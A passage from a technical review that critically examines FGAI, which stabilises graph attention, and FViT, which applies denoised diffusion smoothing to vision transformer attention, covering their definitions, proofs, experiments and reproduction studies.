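| Stable prediction | $D(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)) \le \alpha_2$ for all $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le R_2$ |

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how many top neighbours are compared, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the smallest acceptable overlaps, ideally close to 1. $D$ is a distance between two sets of class probabilities, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the largest acceptable distances. The vectors $\rho$ and $\delta$ are noise added to the attention weights, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ limit its size.

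Hu and colleagues then reduce each pair to a single number. They keep the smaller of the two noise limits (called $R$), the larger of the two overlaps, and the smaller of the two distances. The choice of $R$ is cautious, but the other two choices are not. An attention mechanism with distances $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.3$ is labeled 0.1, although only one of its two distance conditions holds at that level.

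The conditions on the prediction are needed because a ranking of attention weights doesn't capture their size. In the paper's example, the original attention vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the new one is (0.9, 0.051, 0.049). The order is the same, but the node now puts 90% of its attention on one neighbour, and its predicted class may well change.

Three of the four conditions come from *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on text: similar rankings, similar predictions and stable predictions. FGAI adds stable rankings. *SEAT* gave the example of a review that called a film "just plain horrible". Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" shifted a language model's attention and changed its prediction from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive.

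### The gap that a stable ranking needs

Whether the top $k$ can survive noise intact ($\beta_2 = 1$) depends on one number, the gap between the $k$-th largest weight and the next one. If noise can change each entry by up to $\epsilon$, the worst case lowers the $k$-th weight by $\epsilon$ and raises the next by $\epsilon$. The top $k$ is therefore safe only if

$$\tilde w_{(k)} - \tilde w_{(k+1)} > 2\epsilon$$

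For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $k = 1$, the gap is 0.2, so the top neighbour stays the same if each entry changes by less than 0.1. For $k = 2$, the gap is 0.1 and the limit is 0.05. Hu and colleagues measure noise by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). By that measure, the limit equals the gap. For $k = 1$, for example, a total change of 0.2 can produce a tie for first place.

In the FGAI paper, the ideal is $R_1 = \infty$ with $\beta_2 = 1$. No attention vector can reach it unless $k$ covers all the neighbours, since large enough noise can reverse any ranking. The size of the gap is also limited. The weights add up to 1, so the $k$-th largest is at most $1/k$, and a node with $k = 10$ can never have a gap above 0.1.

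The stability condition can also conflict with faithfulness. If a GAT gives ten neighbours almost equal weights, tiny changes will reshuffle the top three, which is harmless because the weights barely differ. To stabilise the ranking, FGAI would have to give some neighbours more weight, and that would change the prediction unless the neighbours' messages are alike.

### The training objective

FGAI turns the four conditions into four terms and minimises their sum, averaged over the nodes:

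$$\min_{\tilde w}\; D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{k_1}(w, \tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert \le R} \mathcal{L}_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho)$$

From left to right, the terms stand for similar prediction, similar ranking, stable prediction and stable ranking. The numbers $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set their relative importance. The two inner maximizations search for the most damaging noise, and the outer minimization adjusts the attention to withstand it.

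Top-k overlap changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Hu and colleagues replace it with a loss $\mathcal{L}_k$ that compares the weights at the top positions of both vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(w, \tilde w) = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\lVert w_S - \tilde w_S\rVert_1 + \lVert \tilde w_{\tilde S} - w_{\tilde S}\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $S$ and $\tilde S$ are the top-k positions of $w$ and $\tilde w$. The loss rewards similar weights and not similar rankings. Take $w$ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $k = 1$. The vector (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) keeps the top neighbour and has a loss of 0.4. The vector (0.4, 0.41, 0.19) puts a different neighbour first and has a loss of only 0.105.

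Training then repeats these steps:

1. Search for the noise $\delta$ that changes the prediction most. Each step moves $\delta$ in the direction that increases the change, then shrinks it back if it has grown larger than $R$.
2. Search in the same way for the noise $\rho$ that raises the ranking loss most.
3. Hold both fixed and adjust $\tilde w$ by one gradient step on the four terms.

As printed, the third step subtracts the gradients of the two ranking terms, which would make the rankings differ more. This is probably a misprint, since those signs would be right for the overlap itself, which training should increase.

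The stable-ranking term has a deeper problem. If we insert $\tilde w$ and $\tilde w + \rho$ into the loss, $\tilde w$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{k}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\lVert \rho_{S}\rVert_1 + \lVert \rho_{S'}\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are now the top-k positions before and after the noise. The weights matter only through the choice of positions, so the gradient with respect to $\tilde w$ is zero almost everywhere. Under the ℓ1 norm, the worst case is always $R/k$, which noise reaches by simply raising the top weight by $R$. The vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) therefore get the same loss for $k = 1$, although the first has a gap 20 times as large. As printed, the term can't widen the gap that a stable ranking needs, and FGAI trains on the same three conditions as SEAT.

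The choice of $k$ also departs from the definition. Its conditions concern the top few neighbours of one node, but Hu and colleagues set $k$ to between 100,000 and 600,000, which they describe as about half of the edges in each graph. The training thus protects the top half of a single ranking of all edges, and a node's first and second neighbours can swap places while both stay in that half.

### Stability and accuracy under attack

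They tested FGAI on five graphs, the largest of which was ogbn-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. The base networks were GAT, GATv2 and a graph transformer, which scores edges with queries and keys as a ViT does. The graph transformer needed too much memory to run on ogbn-arXiv. They compared FGAI with two standard defences, layer normalisation and adversarial training. Layer normalisation rescales the node vectors to a standard size, and adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it learns.

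Two measures of stability compare the network before and after the attack. The first, g-TVD, takes the outputs $y_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for each of the $|N|$ nodes. The second, g-JSD, takes the attention weights $w$ and $\tilde w$ on all $|E|$ edges:

$$\text{g-TVD} = \frac{1}{2|N|}\sum_{i=1}^{|N|} |y_i - \tilde y_i|, \qquad \text{g-JSD} = \frac{1}{2|E|}\Big(\text{KL}(w \,\|\, \bar w) + \text{KL}(\tilde w \,\|\, \bar w)\Big)$$

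Here $\bar w$ is the average of the two attention vectors, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i w_i \log(w_i/\bar w_i)$ for the first pair. Lower is better for both. The results on Amazon-Photo were:

| Network | Training | F1 before | F1 after | g-JSD (× 10⁻⁷) | g-TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Original | 0.82 | 0.24 | 6.67 | 7.41 |
| GAT | Layer normalisation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.45 | 0.06 |
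| GAT | Adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.78 |
| GAT | FGAI | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| GATv2 | Original | 0.80 | 0.37 | 8.77 | 4.63 |
| GATv2 | Layer normalisation | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| GATv2 | Adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 0.42 |
| GATv2 | FGAI | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.28 |

After the attack, FGAI had the highest F1 in 13 of the 14 combinations of network and graph. The exception is GATv2 on Amazon-Photo, where adversarial training scored higher. A defence could help the graph transformer less, because its F1 on Amazon-Photo fell only from 0.85 to 0.81 without one.

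Layer normalisation gave GAT far more stable outputs than FGAI did, but much lower accuracy. On ogbn-arXiv, its g-TVD was 0.09, against 3.28 for FGAI, and its F1 was 0.07, against 0.68. A network that ignores its input would have a perfect g-TVD, so g-TVD means little without accuracy. For this reason, Hu and colleagues dismiss the results where a baseline is more stable than FGAI. That is fair for layer normalisation but not always for adversarial training. On ogbn-arXiv, adversarial training gave GAT a g-TVD of 1.13 and nearly the same F1 after the attack as FGAI (0.674 against 0.676).

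The absolute values are hard to interpret. g-TVD can't exceed 1 for class probabilities, but many of the reported values do, so probably either the outputs were not probabilities or the scale differs from the formula. The g-JSD values are surprisingly small. The original GAT's score on Amazon-Photo, multiplied by the graph's 119,043 edges, gives a total of 0.08, but a single node that moved all its attention to different neighbours would add 0.69. Either the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 1 over the whole graph, or the attention hardly changed while the predictions collapsed. They report no top-k overlap scores, although the definition depends on them, and show top-k neighbours only in drawings of selected nodes.

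An ablation on Amazon-Photo casts doubt on how much the stability terms contribute to the robustness. Without the stable-ranking term, GAT's F1 after the attack was 0.859, against 0.864 for the full method, and its g-JSD was slightly better, as expected for a term with no gradient. But the graph transformer lost 7 points without it, so the code may differ from the printed formula, or results may vary between runs. Dropping the stable-prediction term lowered GAT's F1 further, to 0.818. With both terms removed, F1 was still 0.814, compared with 0.24 for the original GAT. Most of the protection therefore came from retraining the attention to imitate a network that is itself fragile. Hu and colleagues don't explain this, and it would be the first thing to check in a replication.

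FGAI appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and no independent group seems to have published a replication so far.

### The F-slope test

Stability scores can't show whether the top-ranked edges matter to the network. For that, Hu and colleagues designed a removal test called F-slope. They rank the edges by attention weight and delete a share $r$ of them, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. At each step they record

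$$F_{\text{acc}}(r) = \frac{\text{nodes in } T \text{ that the network still classifies correctly}}{|T|}$$

where $T$ is the set of nodes that it classified correctly to begin with. They fit a straight line to the six values and take its slope. Deleting the highest-weighted edges first gives $F^+_{\text{slope}}$, which should fall steeply. Deleting the lowest-weighted first gives $F^-_{\text{slope}}$, which should stay nearly flat. A slope of −1.28 means that each further tenth of the edges costs about 13 percentage points.

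These slopes are the most direct evidence about faithfulness. For the original GAT on Amazon-Photo, they were −1.28 and −0.38 on the clean graph, so its attention carried information about which edges mattered. After the attack, $F^-_{\text{slope}}$ was +1.06, which means deleting the lowest-weighted edges improved the predictions. With FGAI, the slopes after the attack were −1.15 and −0.20.

Hu and colleagues read the positive slope as a complete loss of interpretability. But the share of correct nodes starts at 1 on a clean graph, so it can rise only if the attack has lowered it and the deletions partly undo the attack. One explanation is that the harmful edges had small attention weights but carried large messages. The attention ranking would then be unfaithful because it ignored the messages, not because it was unstable.

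Adversarial training gave GAT slopes of −1.13 and −0.39 on the attacked Amazon-Photo graph, close to FGAI's, although the FGAI paper states that only FGAI keeps its interpretability on attacked graphs. On attacked Coauthor-Physics, a graph of researchers linked by joint papers, the original GAT had a slightly steeper $F^+_{\text{slope}}$ than FGAI (0.805 against 0.797, ignoring signs), contrary to the paper's claim that FGAI's is always steeper.

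On clean graphs, the ranking did not become more faithful overall. The table gives the difference in steepness between the two slopes for GAT. A larger difference is better.

| Clean graph | Original GAT | FGAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.85 | 0.70 |

F-slope has a further weakness, beyond those of edge removal in general, because it ranks the edges of the whole graph together even though attention weights depend on how many neighbours share them. A node that attends equally to itself and its neighbours gives each a weight of about 0.33 if it has two neighbours and about 0.01 if it has 99. Deleting the edges with the highest weights first will therefore cut off the poorly connected nodes, which could produce a steep slope even in a network that treats all of a node's neighbours alike.

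A comparison with random removal around the same node would avoid this. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a random control for a network on hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two nodes. On the NTU2012 dataset, removing the highest-weighted neighbour lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as random removal. For the top ten neighbours, the ratio was 3.0.

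### Inherited rankings and noise in the wrong place

A misleading ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Suppose a node gives neighbour A a weight of 0.7 and neighbour B a weight of 0.3, but the message from A is a zero vector, so A ranks first while contributing nothing to the output. Keeping the attention unchanged ($\tilde w = w$) preserves both the ranking and the prediction, and A stays first under any change of less than 0.2 per entry. Noise in A's weight has no effect on the output, and small noise in B's weight has only a small effect.

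FGAI thus keeps any flaws in the original attention weights, including the fixed ranking of neighbours that Brody and colleagues found in GAT. In deeper networks, those weights may be a poor guide to which edges matter. For a three-layer GAT on Cora, Shin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between layer-averaged attention and the effect of suppressing an edge.

Training with FGAI also changes the network's predictions. On the clean Amazon-Photo graph, F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.87, so FGAI classifies at least 4 or 5 nodes in every hundred differently from the original GAT. That helps if the aim is a better classifier, but the attention then explains the retrained network rather than the GAT that someone wanted to understand.

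The other weakness is that FGAI adds noise to the attention vector, whereas the instability begins with changes to the graph. Hu and colleagues' counterpart for ViTs adds noise to the image. They argue that new edges, new nodes and random variation in training all change the attention vector, so making it resistant to noise should protect against all of them. Adding noise there also means they don't have to trace every change in the graph through to the ranking.

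But a change to the graph alters the messages as well as the weights. A node's output depends on $\sum_u \tilde w_u W h_u$, so an attacker who changes the features $h_u$ can change the prediction even if every weight stays the same. The conditions also don't limit how far a change in the graph can move the weights. If a node with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gains a neighbour that scores as high as its first, the weights become (0.33, 0.2, 0.13, 0.33). The top weight drops by 0.17, which exceeds the change of 0.1 per entry for which the ranking was guaranteed to stay the same.

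But the three old neighbours stay in the same order. In the first layer of a GAT, an edge's score depends only on the two nodes it joins, so a new neighbour can rank among the others but can't reorder them. If the network uses the new neighbour's message, a faithful explanation should include that neighbour.

Stability scores also depend on the choice of perturbation. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) scored the same explanations twice, using a different similarity measure each time to pick the altered graphs for comparison, and got different stability scores. Hu and colleagues tested FGAI's node classification with one kind of attack at one strength.

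## Stabilising vision transformer attention with noise and denoising (FViT)

Faithful Vision Transformers (FViTs) have the same goal as FGAI, but for images and without retraining the network. The method adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a second network, and then runs the ViT on the result. Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) because a slight change to an image can move a ViT's heat map to the wrong region and change its prediction. They published the paper at ICML in 2024 under a slightly longer title.

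### Two conditions on nearby images

Let $f(x)$ be the attention vector for image $x$, with one number per patch, and let $\bar y(x)$ be the class probabilities. A ViT counts as faithful within a radius $R$ if two conditions hold for every image $x'$ with $\lVert x - x'\rVert \le R$:

$$V_k\big(f(x'), f(x)\big) \ge \beta \quad \text{(top-k robustness)}, \qquad D\big(\bar y(x), \bar y(x')\big) \le \gamma \quad \text{(prediction robustness)}$$

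$V_k$ is the top-k overlap from FGAI, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. With $k = 20$ and $\beta = 0.9$, at least 18 of the 20 highest-scored patches must stay in the top 20. The conditions cover every image within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could find, so verifying them requires a proof, not just tests on examples.

These are FGAI's two stability conditions. FViT has no counterpart to the other two, which keep the new attention and predictions close to those of the original network.

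The definition is also unclear about which vector it refers to. Hu and colleagues first define the output of self-attention as a matrix with a vector for each patch, then treat it as one number per patch. In their proofs, these numbers are probabilities that add up to 1, but in their experiments they come from Chefer's method, which combines attention with gradients and relevance.

### Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, step by step

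The procedure, called Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), is almost the same as the one that *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used to protect classifiers. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover clean images from noisy ones.

1. Add noise. Every colour value of the image gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
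2. Match the noise to a timestep. During training, the diffusion model sees images of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $a_t$ falls as the timestep $t$ rises. Multiplying the noisy image from step 1 by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{a_t}\,\sigma\varepsilon$. The two agree if $a_t\sigma^2 = 1 - a_t$, so the right timestep is the one with $\sigma^2 = (1-a_t)/a_t$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, that means $a_t = 0.8$.
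3. Denoise. The diffusion model estimates the clean image.
4. Run the ViT on the estimate and record the heat map and the predicted class.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, average the maps, and count how often each class comes up.

Diffusion models usually denoise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues use a single pass and found that classifiers were more accurate after one pass than after many steps. They attribute this to the new noise that each extra step adds, which destroys information that the denoiser then has to fill in. This matters for explanations too, since a ViT can only attend to what the denoiser has kept or added.

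Hu and colleagues describe 45 denoising steps for their default noise of $\sigma = 8/255$, but they seem to use a single pass, because a noisy copy took almost as long at timestep 8 (0.318 seconds) as at timestep 193 (0.333 seconds). The number 45 also does not match the noise schedule they describe, for which the formula in step 2 gives a timestep of about 6, or about 16 if colour values run from −1 to 1. They may have set the denoiser for more noise than 8/255.

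The guarantee is for the average in step 5, but their experiments also replace that average. Instead, they drop the lowest 10% of pixels from each map, take the maximum of the maps at every pixel, and rescale the result.

### Why noise limits the effect of a small change

Adding noise to an image produces a normal distribution of possible images centred on the original. If the distributions for two similar images overlap heavily, no later step can reliably distinguish between them, so the outputs must be similar too.

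The proof measures the overlap with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and an order $\alpha > 1$,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under $P$ than under $Q$. For two clouds at distance $R$, only the direction from one centre to the other matters, so we can put $Q$ at 0 and $P$ at $R$ on a line. Dividing the two normal densities gives

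$$\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} = \exp\Big(\frac{2Rz - R^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

For normal noise, the average of $\exp(sz)$ under $Q$ is $\exp(s^2\sigma^2/2)$. With $s = \alpha R/\sigma^2$, the expectation in the definition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\Big)^{\alpha} = \exp\Big(\frac{\alpha^2R^2 - \alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

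Everything after the noise is the same procedure for both images. Such processing can make two distributions more alike but can't increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the outputs is therefore also at most $\alpha R^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the prediction condition holds if

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}$$

For $\alpha = 2$, $R = 0.5$ and a limit of $\gamma = 0.25$, the noise variance must be at least $2 \times 0.25 / 0.5 = 1$. If colour values run from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is at least as large as their whole range.

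Hu and colleagues apply the same bound directly to the average attention map, which needs a further argument. If the scores in each map add up to 1, we can pick one patch at random after each noisy run, with a probability equal to its score. A patch's overall chance of being picked is then its average score across runs. The random pick is only one more processing step, so the bound also holds for the average map.

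### From a small divergence to a fixed class and ranking

A limit on the divergence is useful only if it rules out a change of class. Suppose a ViT assigns the classes cat, dog and fox to 70%, 20% and 10% of the noisy copies. The cheapest way to unseat "cat" is to shift the shares until cat and dog are tied. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest shares, the top class can't change as long as

$$\gamma < -\ln\Big(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\Big(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-\alpha} + p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big)$$

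With $\alpha = 2$ the right-hand side is 0.33, so the limit of 0.25 is enough to protect the prediction "cat".

Hu and colleagues printed this theorem with $\le$ instead of $<$. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), who tried to reproduce the paper in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, pointed out that the theorem fails when the two sides are equal. Their counterexample uses the underlying lemma in the wrong direction, but their conclusion is correct. In the earlier example, shares of 43%, 43% and 14% make the two sides equal and "cat" only ties for first place, a case that the strict inequality excludes, so the theorem holds with $<$.

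The ranking of patches works in the same way. It follows a proof by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, who averaged the heat maps of noisy images to stabilise explanations of convolutional networks. They looked for the smallest divergence that breaks the top-k condition. For average scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, their formula gives 0.051. Keeping the first patch in place for $R = 0.5$ therefore requires a noise variance above $0.25/0.051$, or about 4.9, which is more than six times the 0.77 required to keep the class "cat".

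Kurek and colleagues judged Hu and colleagues' proof of this second theorem insufficient. One objection was that its key lemma minimises the divergence over vectors that keep the top-k overlap, when it should use vectors that break it. The lemma is wrong as printed, because the smallest divergence among vectors that keep the overlap is zero. But the calculation that follows uses a vector that breaks the overlap, and it gives a valid limit for a single displaced patch. In the example this limit is 0.049, slightly different from 0.051 because Hu and colleagues take the divergence in the other direction, which is allowed because the bound for the noise is the same in both directions.

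They also objected that the proof refers to "utility robustness", which the paper never defines. The inequality with that name is the prediction condition from the definition, so this looks like a naming mistake.

The replacement theorem also has an error. Kurek and colleagues correctly derive that $\sigma^2$ must be greater than one bound for the ranking and another for the class. They then combine the two as $\sigma^2 \le \max\{\dots\}$, a condition that, read literally, would be met with no noise at all. The derivation supports $\sigma^2 > \max\{\dots\}$, which in the example means a variance above 4.9.

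Hu and colleagues' algorithm also computes the radius for a real image using shares taken directly from the noisy copies, a practical gap that neither theorem addresses. If ten out of ten copies get the same class, the formula gives an infinite radius. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by running 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and using a cautious statistical estimate of the winning share. At 0.32 seconds per copy, that would take DDS almost an hour per image.

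### Near-optimal noise and the cost of many pixels

Hu and colleagues also ask whether another kind of noise could give the same protection with less damage to the image. They measure damage by the largest change to any colour value, and prove that its expected size must be at least of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,R}{\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha}\,R/\sqrt{2\gamma}$. A 224 × 224 image has $d = 150{,}528$ colour values, and the largest of that many normal draws is typically a little under $5\sigma$. Gaussian noise is therefore optimal up to a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the image. The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, the study of how much noise is needed to hide one person's record in a dataset. It treats the image as a dataset with a single record.

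The result is narrower than its wording suggests, because the proof assumes that the noisy images themselves are hard to tell apart, while the definition requires this only of the maps and predictions. For example, a ViT that gives every image the same map and the same class meets the definition without noise. The theorem therefore shows only that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice when the guarantee comes from making the noisy images hard to tell apart.

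So far, $R$ has been the Euclidean distance between two images (the ℓ2 norm). Attacks more often limit the change to each colour value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). If every one of $d$ values can change by $R$, the Euclidean distance can reach $\sqrt{d}\,R$, and the required variance grows by a factor of $d$:

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{d\,\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}$$

For fixed noise, the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 388 here. Hu and colleagues' algorithm divides it by $d$, which is safe but makes the radius far smaller than necessary. The lower bound on the noise has $\sqrt d$ in the denominator in the main text but in the numerator in the appendix. Only the appendix version supports the claim that Gaussian noise is near-optimal in this case.

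The factor $d$ puts the experiments far outside the guarantee. Their attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ as before, a guarantee against them would need noise with a standard deviation of 24, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, but the default is 0.03. Any protection FViT shows against these attacks is therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorems.

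### The original experiments

Hu and colleagues tested DDS on ViT, DeiT (a ViT with a different training recipe) and Swin (a variant that computes attention within small windows). They attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and compared the heat maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects. The main score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline by the total area they cover, then averages the result over object and background.

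For ViT on ImageNet under attack, DDS raised the mIoU of Chefer's method from 0.62 to 0.65 and its pixel accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76. DDS scored best for nearly every network and dataset in the main comparison. However, these scores measure agreement with outlines, which is evidence of plausibility and not faithfulness. The numbers are also strangely regular. Kurek and colleagues noticed that each explanation method scores exactly 0.02 above the previous one on every map score, and that DeiT and Swin score exactly 0.01 and 0.02 above ViT, with only two exceptions in the comparison. In the same table, ViT's accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.82 across the five methods without DDS. That can't be right if only the explanation differs, because computing a heat map doesn't change the prediction.

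A separate test of accuracy under attack gave very different numbers:

| Defence | Attack of 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise only | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoising only | 83% | 81% | 81% | 74% |
| Both (FViT) | 89% | 87% | 83% | 81% |

Every accuracy in this test is a multiple of 1/47, so the sample was probably 47 images, and the last two rows differ by a single image at 8/255. The denoiser clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the noise, which the guarantee depends on, adds almost nothing by itself.

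The ablation has a similar inconsistency. The undefended network in it has a robust accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 99.5% for the full method, 98.2% without the noise and 96.4% without the denoiser. The attack in that experiment must have been much weaker, or the measure must have been different.

The ablation also includes the same erasure tests that Chefer and colleagues ran:

| Version | Highest-scored pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored pixels first (higher is better) |
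|---|---|---|
| Full DDS | 15.29 | 63.23 |
| Without the noise | 18.51 | 54.65 |
| Without the denoiser | 21.36 | 50.53 |
| Without either | 38.13 | 48.58 |

These results come closer to testing faithfulness than the outlines do. They suggest that maps from attacked images rank pixels better after DDS and that both parts of the method help. Hu and colleagues report the same advantage for attacks up to 32/255.

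DDS reduces accuracy on clean images unless the noise is weak. ViT scored 85.2% without DDS, 86.4% with noise of 2/255, 84.8% with 5/255 and 79.6% with 10/255. Random noise, as opposed to an attack, hardly affected the original network. It classified 95.7% of the small sample correctly with Gaussian noise of 4/255, and FViT did no better at any setting.

Another experiment checked how tight the guaranteed radius is. Hu and colleagues took images that FViT classified correctly within its computed radius $R$ and searched for adversarial examples further out. They found one 23% of the time within $1.5R$ and 64% of the time within $2R$, so the radius is not hugely conservative for the predicted class. But they searched for changes of class, not changes in the top patches, and their evaluation measures don't include top-k overlap, even though the first condition concerns only that overlap.

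The FViT paper reports a "faithfulness score", the reciprocal of the average difference between a heat map and a ground-truth map. This score rose from 3.3 to 11.9 when the attack grew from 2/255 to 4/255, which would be surprising if it measured resistance to attacks.

### The reproduction

Kurek and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the ImageNet experiments. The only code they could find was a demonstration notebook by one of the original researchers, who told them it was out of date but did not send the newer version. Following the notebook, they used two noisy copies of each image. The table shows their mIoU scores on 4,276 images under the 8/255 attack, next to the original scores for ViT without DDS.

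| Explanation method | ViT, original paper | ViT | ViT + DDS | DeiT | DeiT + DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Chefer's method | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

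The reproduction confirmed the main result. Under attack, DDS improved Chefer's method on ViT from 0.52 to 0.58, a larger gain than the original paper's 0.62 to 0.65. The baselines scored lower than in the original paper and ranked in a different order. Without an attack, Chefer's method scores 0.62 in both Chefer's own paper and the reproduction, so in the reproduction the attack lowered the score by 0.10 and DDS recovered 0.06 of that. The original paper reports the same 0.62 under attack, which would mean the attack had no effect on Chefer's method.

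Hu and colleagues present DDS as a plug-in for any explanation method. On ViT it helped all six methods, though relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, barely improved. On DeiT, raw attention, rollout and relevance propagation all got slightly worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS helps the methods that use gradients. Rollout on ViT doesn't fit this explanation, since it uses no gradients but gained as much as Chefer's method. Attribution Rollout, a later method that the original paper did not test, gave the best results on both networks with DDS.

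The erasure tests used a sample of 4,000 images. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original, but attack strength made less difference.

Hu and colleagues call DDS fast and promising for large-scale use, but the reproduction found it slow. One pass over the segmentation images with ViT and Chefer's method took 56 minutes without DDS and just over 10 hours with it. For Grad-CAM on DeiT, the runtime rose almost fourteenfold. The code caused part of the slowdown because it denoised one image at a time and left the processor partly idle. But the certificates need thousands of noisy copies rather than two.

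In a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025) also ran into difficulties but found that the main claims held. They tried other diffusion models as denoisers too.

### Does stability make a map faithful?

Hu and colleagues divide faithfulness into two properties. An explanation is complete if it covers everything relevant to the prediction, and stable if it withstands slight changes and remains consistent with human understanding. They hold that self-attention is already complete, so only its stability needs fixing. Stability also matters in practice, they argue, because noise can easily distort an unstable explanation and confuse its users, and because nobody can rely on such an explanation to diagnose a model.

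The practical reasons are good, but the claim of completeness is weak, because a patch with a zero value vector can have a large attention weight and contribute nothing. Hu and colleagues also warn that attention in the deeper layers may be unreliable as an explanation, and they use Chefer's method instead of raw attention for their own maps.

Without completeness, the two conditions aren't enough for faithfulness. A map that always highlights the four central patches satisfies the top-k condition for every radius. A ViT with such attention could still classify images, because the value vectors carry the images' content, and it counts as an FViT if its predictions are robust. Very strong noise has a similar effect. If it leaves nothing of the original image, the denoiser generates a picture from noise alone, so the average map and prediction are the same for every input.

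Kurek and colleagues reach the same conclusion and would rather call the result a "robust ViT". They are right that the definition covers only stability, and not proximity or connectedness, though these three criteria are a slightly odd choice because they come from a paper on counterfactual explanations.

Under the prediction assumption, an unstable map still counts against a method when the prediction stays the same. DDS also has an advantage over the method of Liu and colleagues, which smooths only the map and leaves the prediction unchanged. In an FViT, the map and the prediction both come from the denoised images, so the map at least describes the computation that produced the answer. But that computation includes the denoiser as well as the ViT, so the map is less informative about the ViT alone.

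The comparisons under attack are harder to interpret. As in the earlier GAT example, a faithful map should change if the attack changes the prediction. If an undefended ViT mistakes a dog for a cat and its map no longer highlights the dog, the map's mIoU falls even if it correctly shows what the model relied on. A fairer test would use only attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged, as Liu and colleagues do, although the computation behind the prediction may still have changed.

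Hu and colleagues also write that an explanation should be sensitive to changes in important patches and stable under noise. Their definition includes only stability. Adding sensitivity would rule out the constant map, but it would also require a way to identify the important patches without relying on the map itself.

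## Propagating the output back to the input without loss

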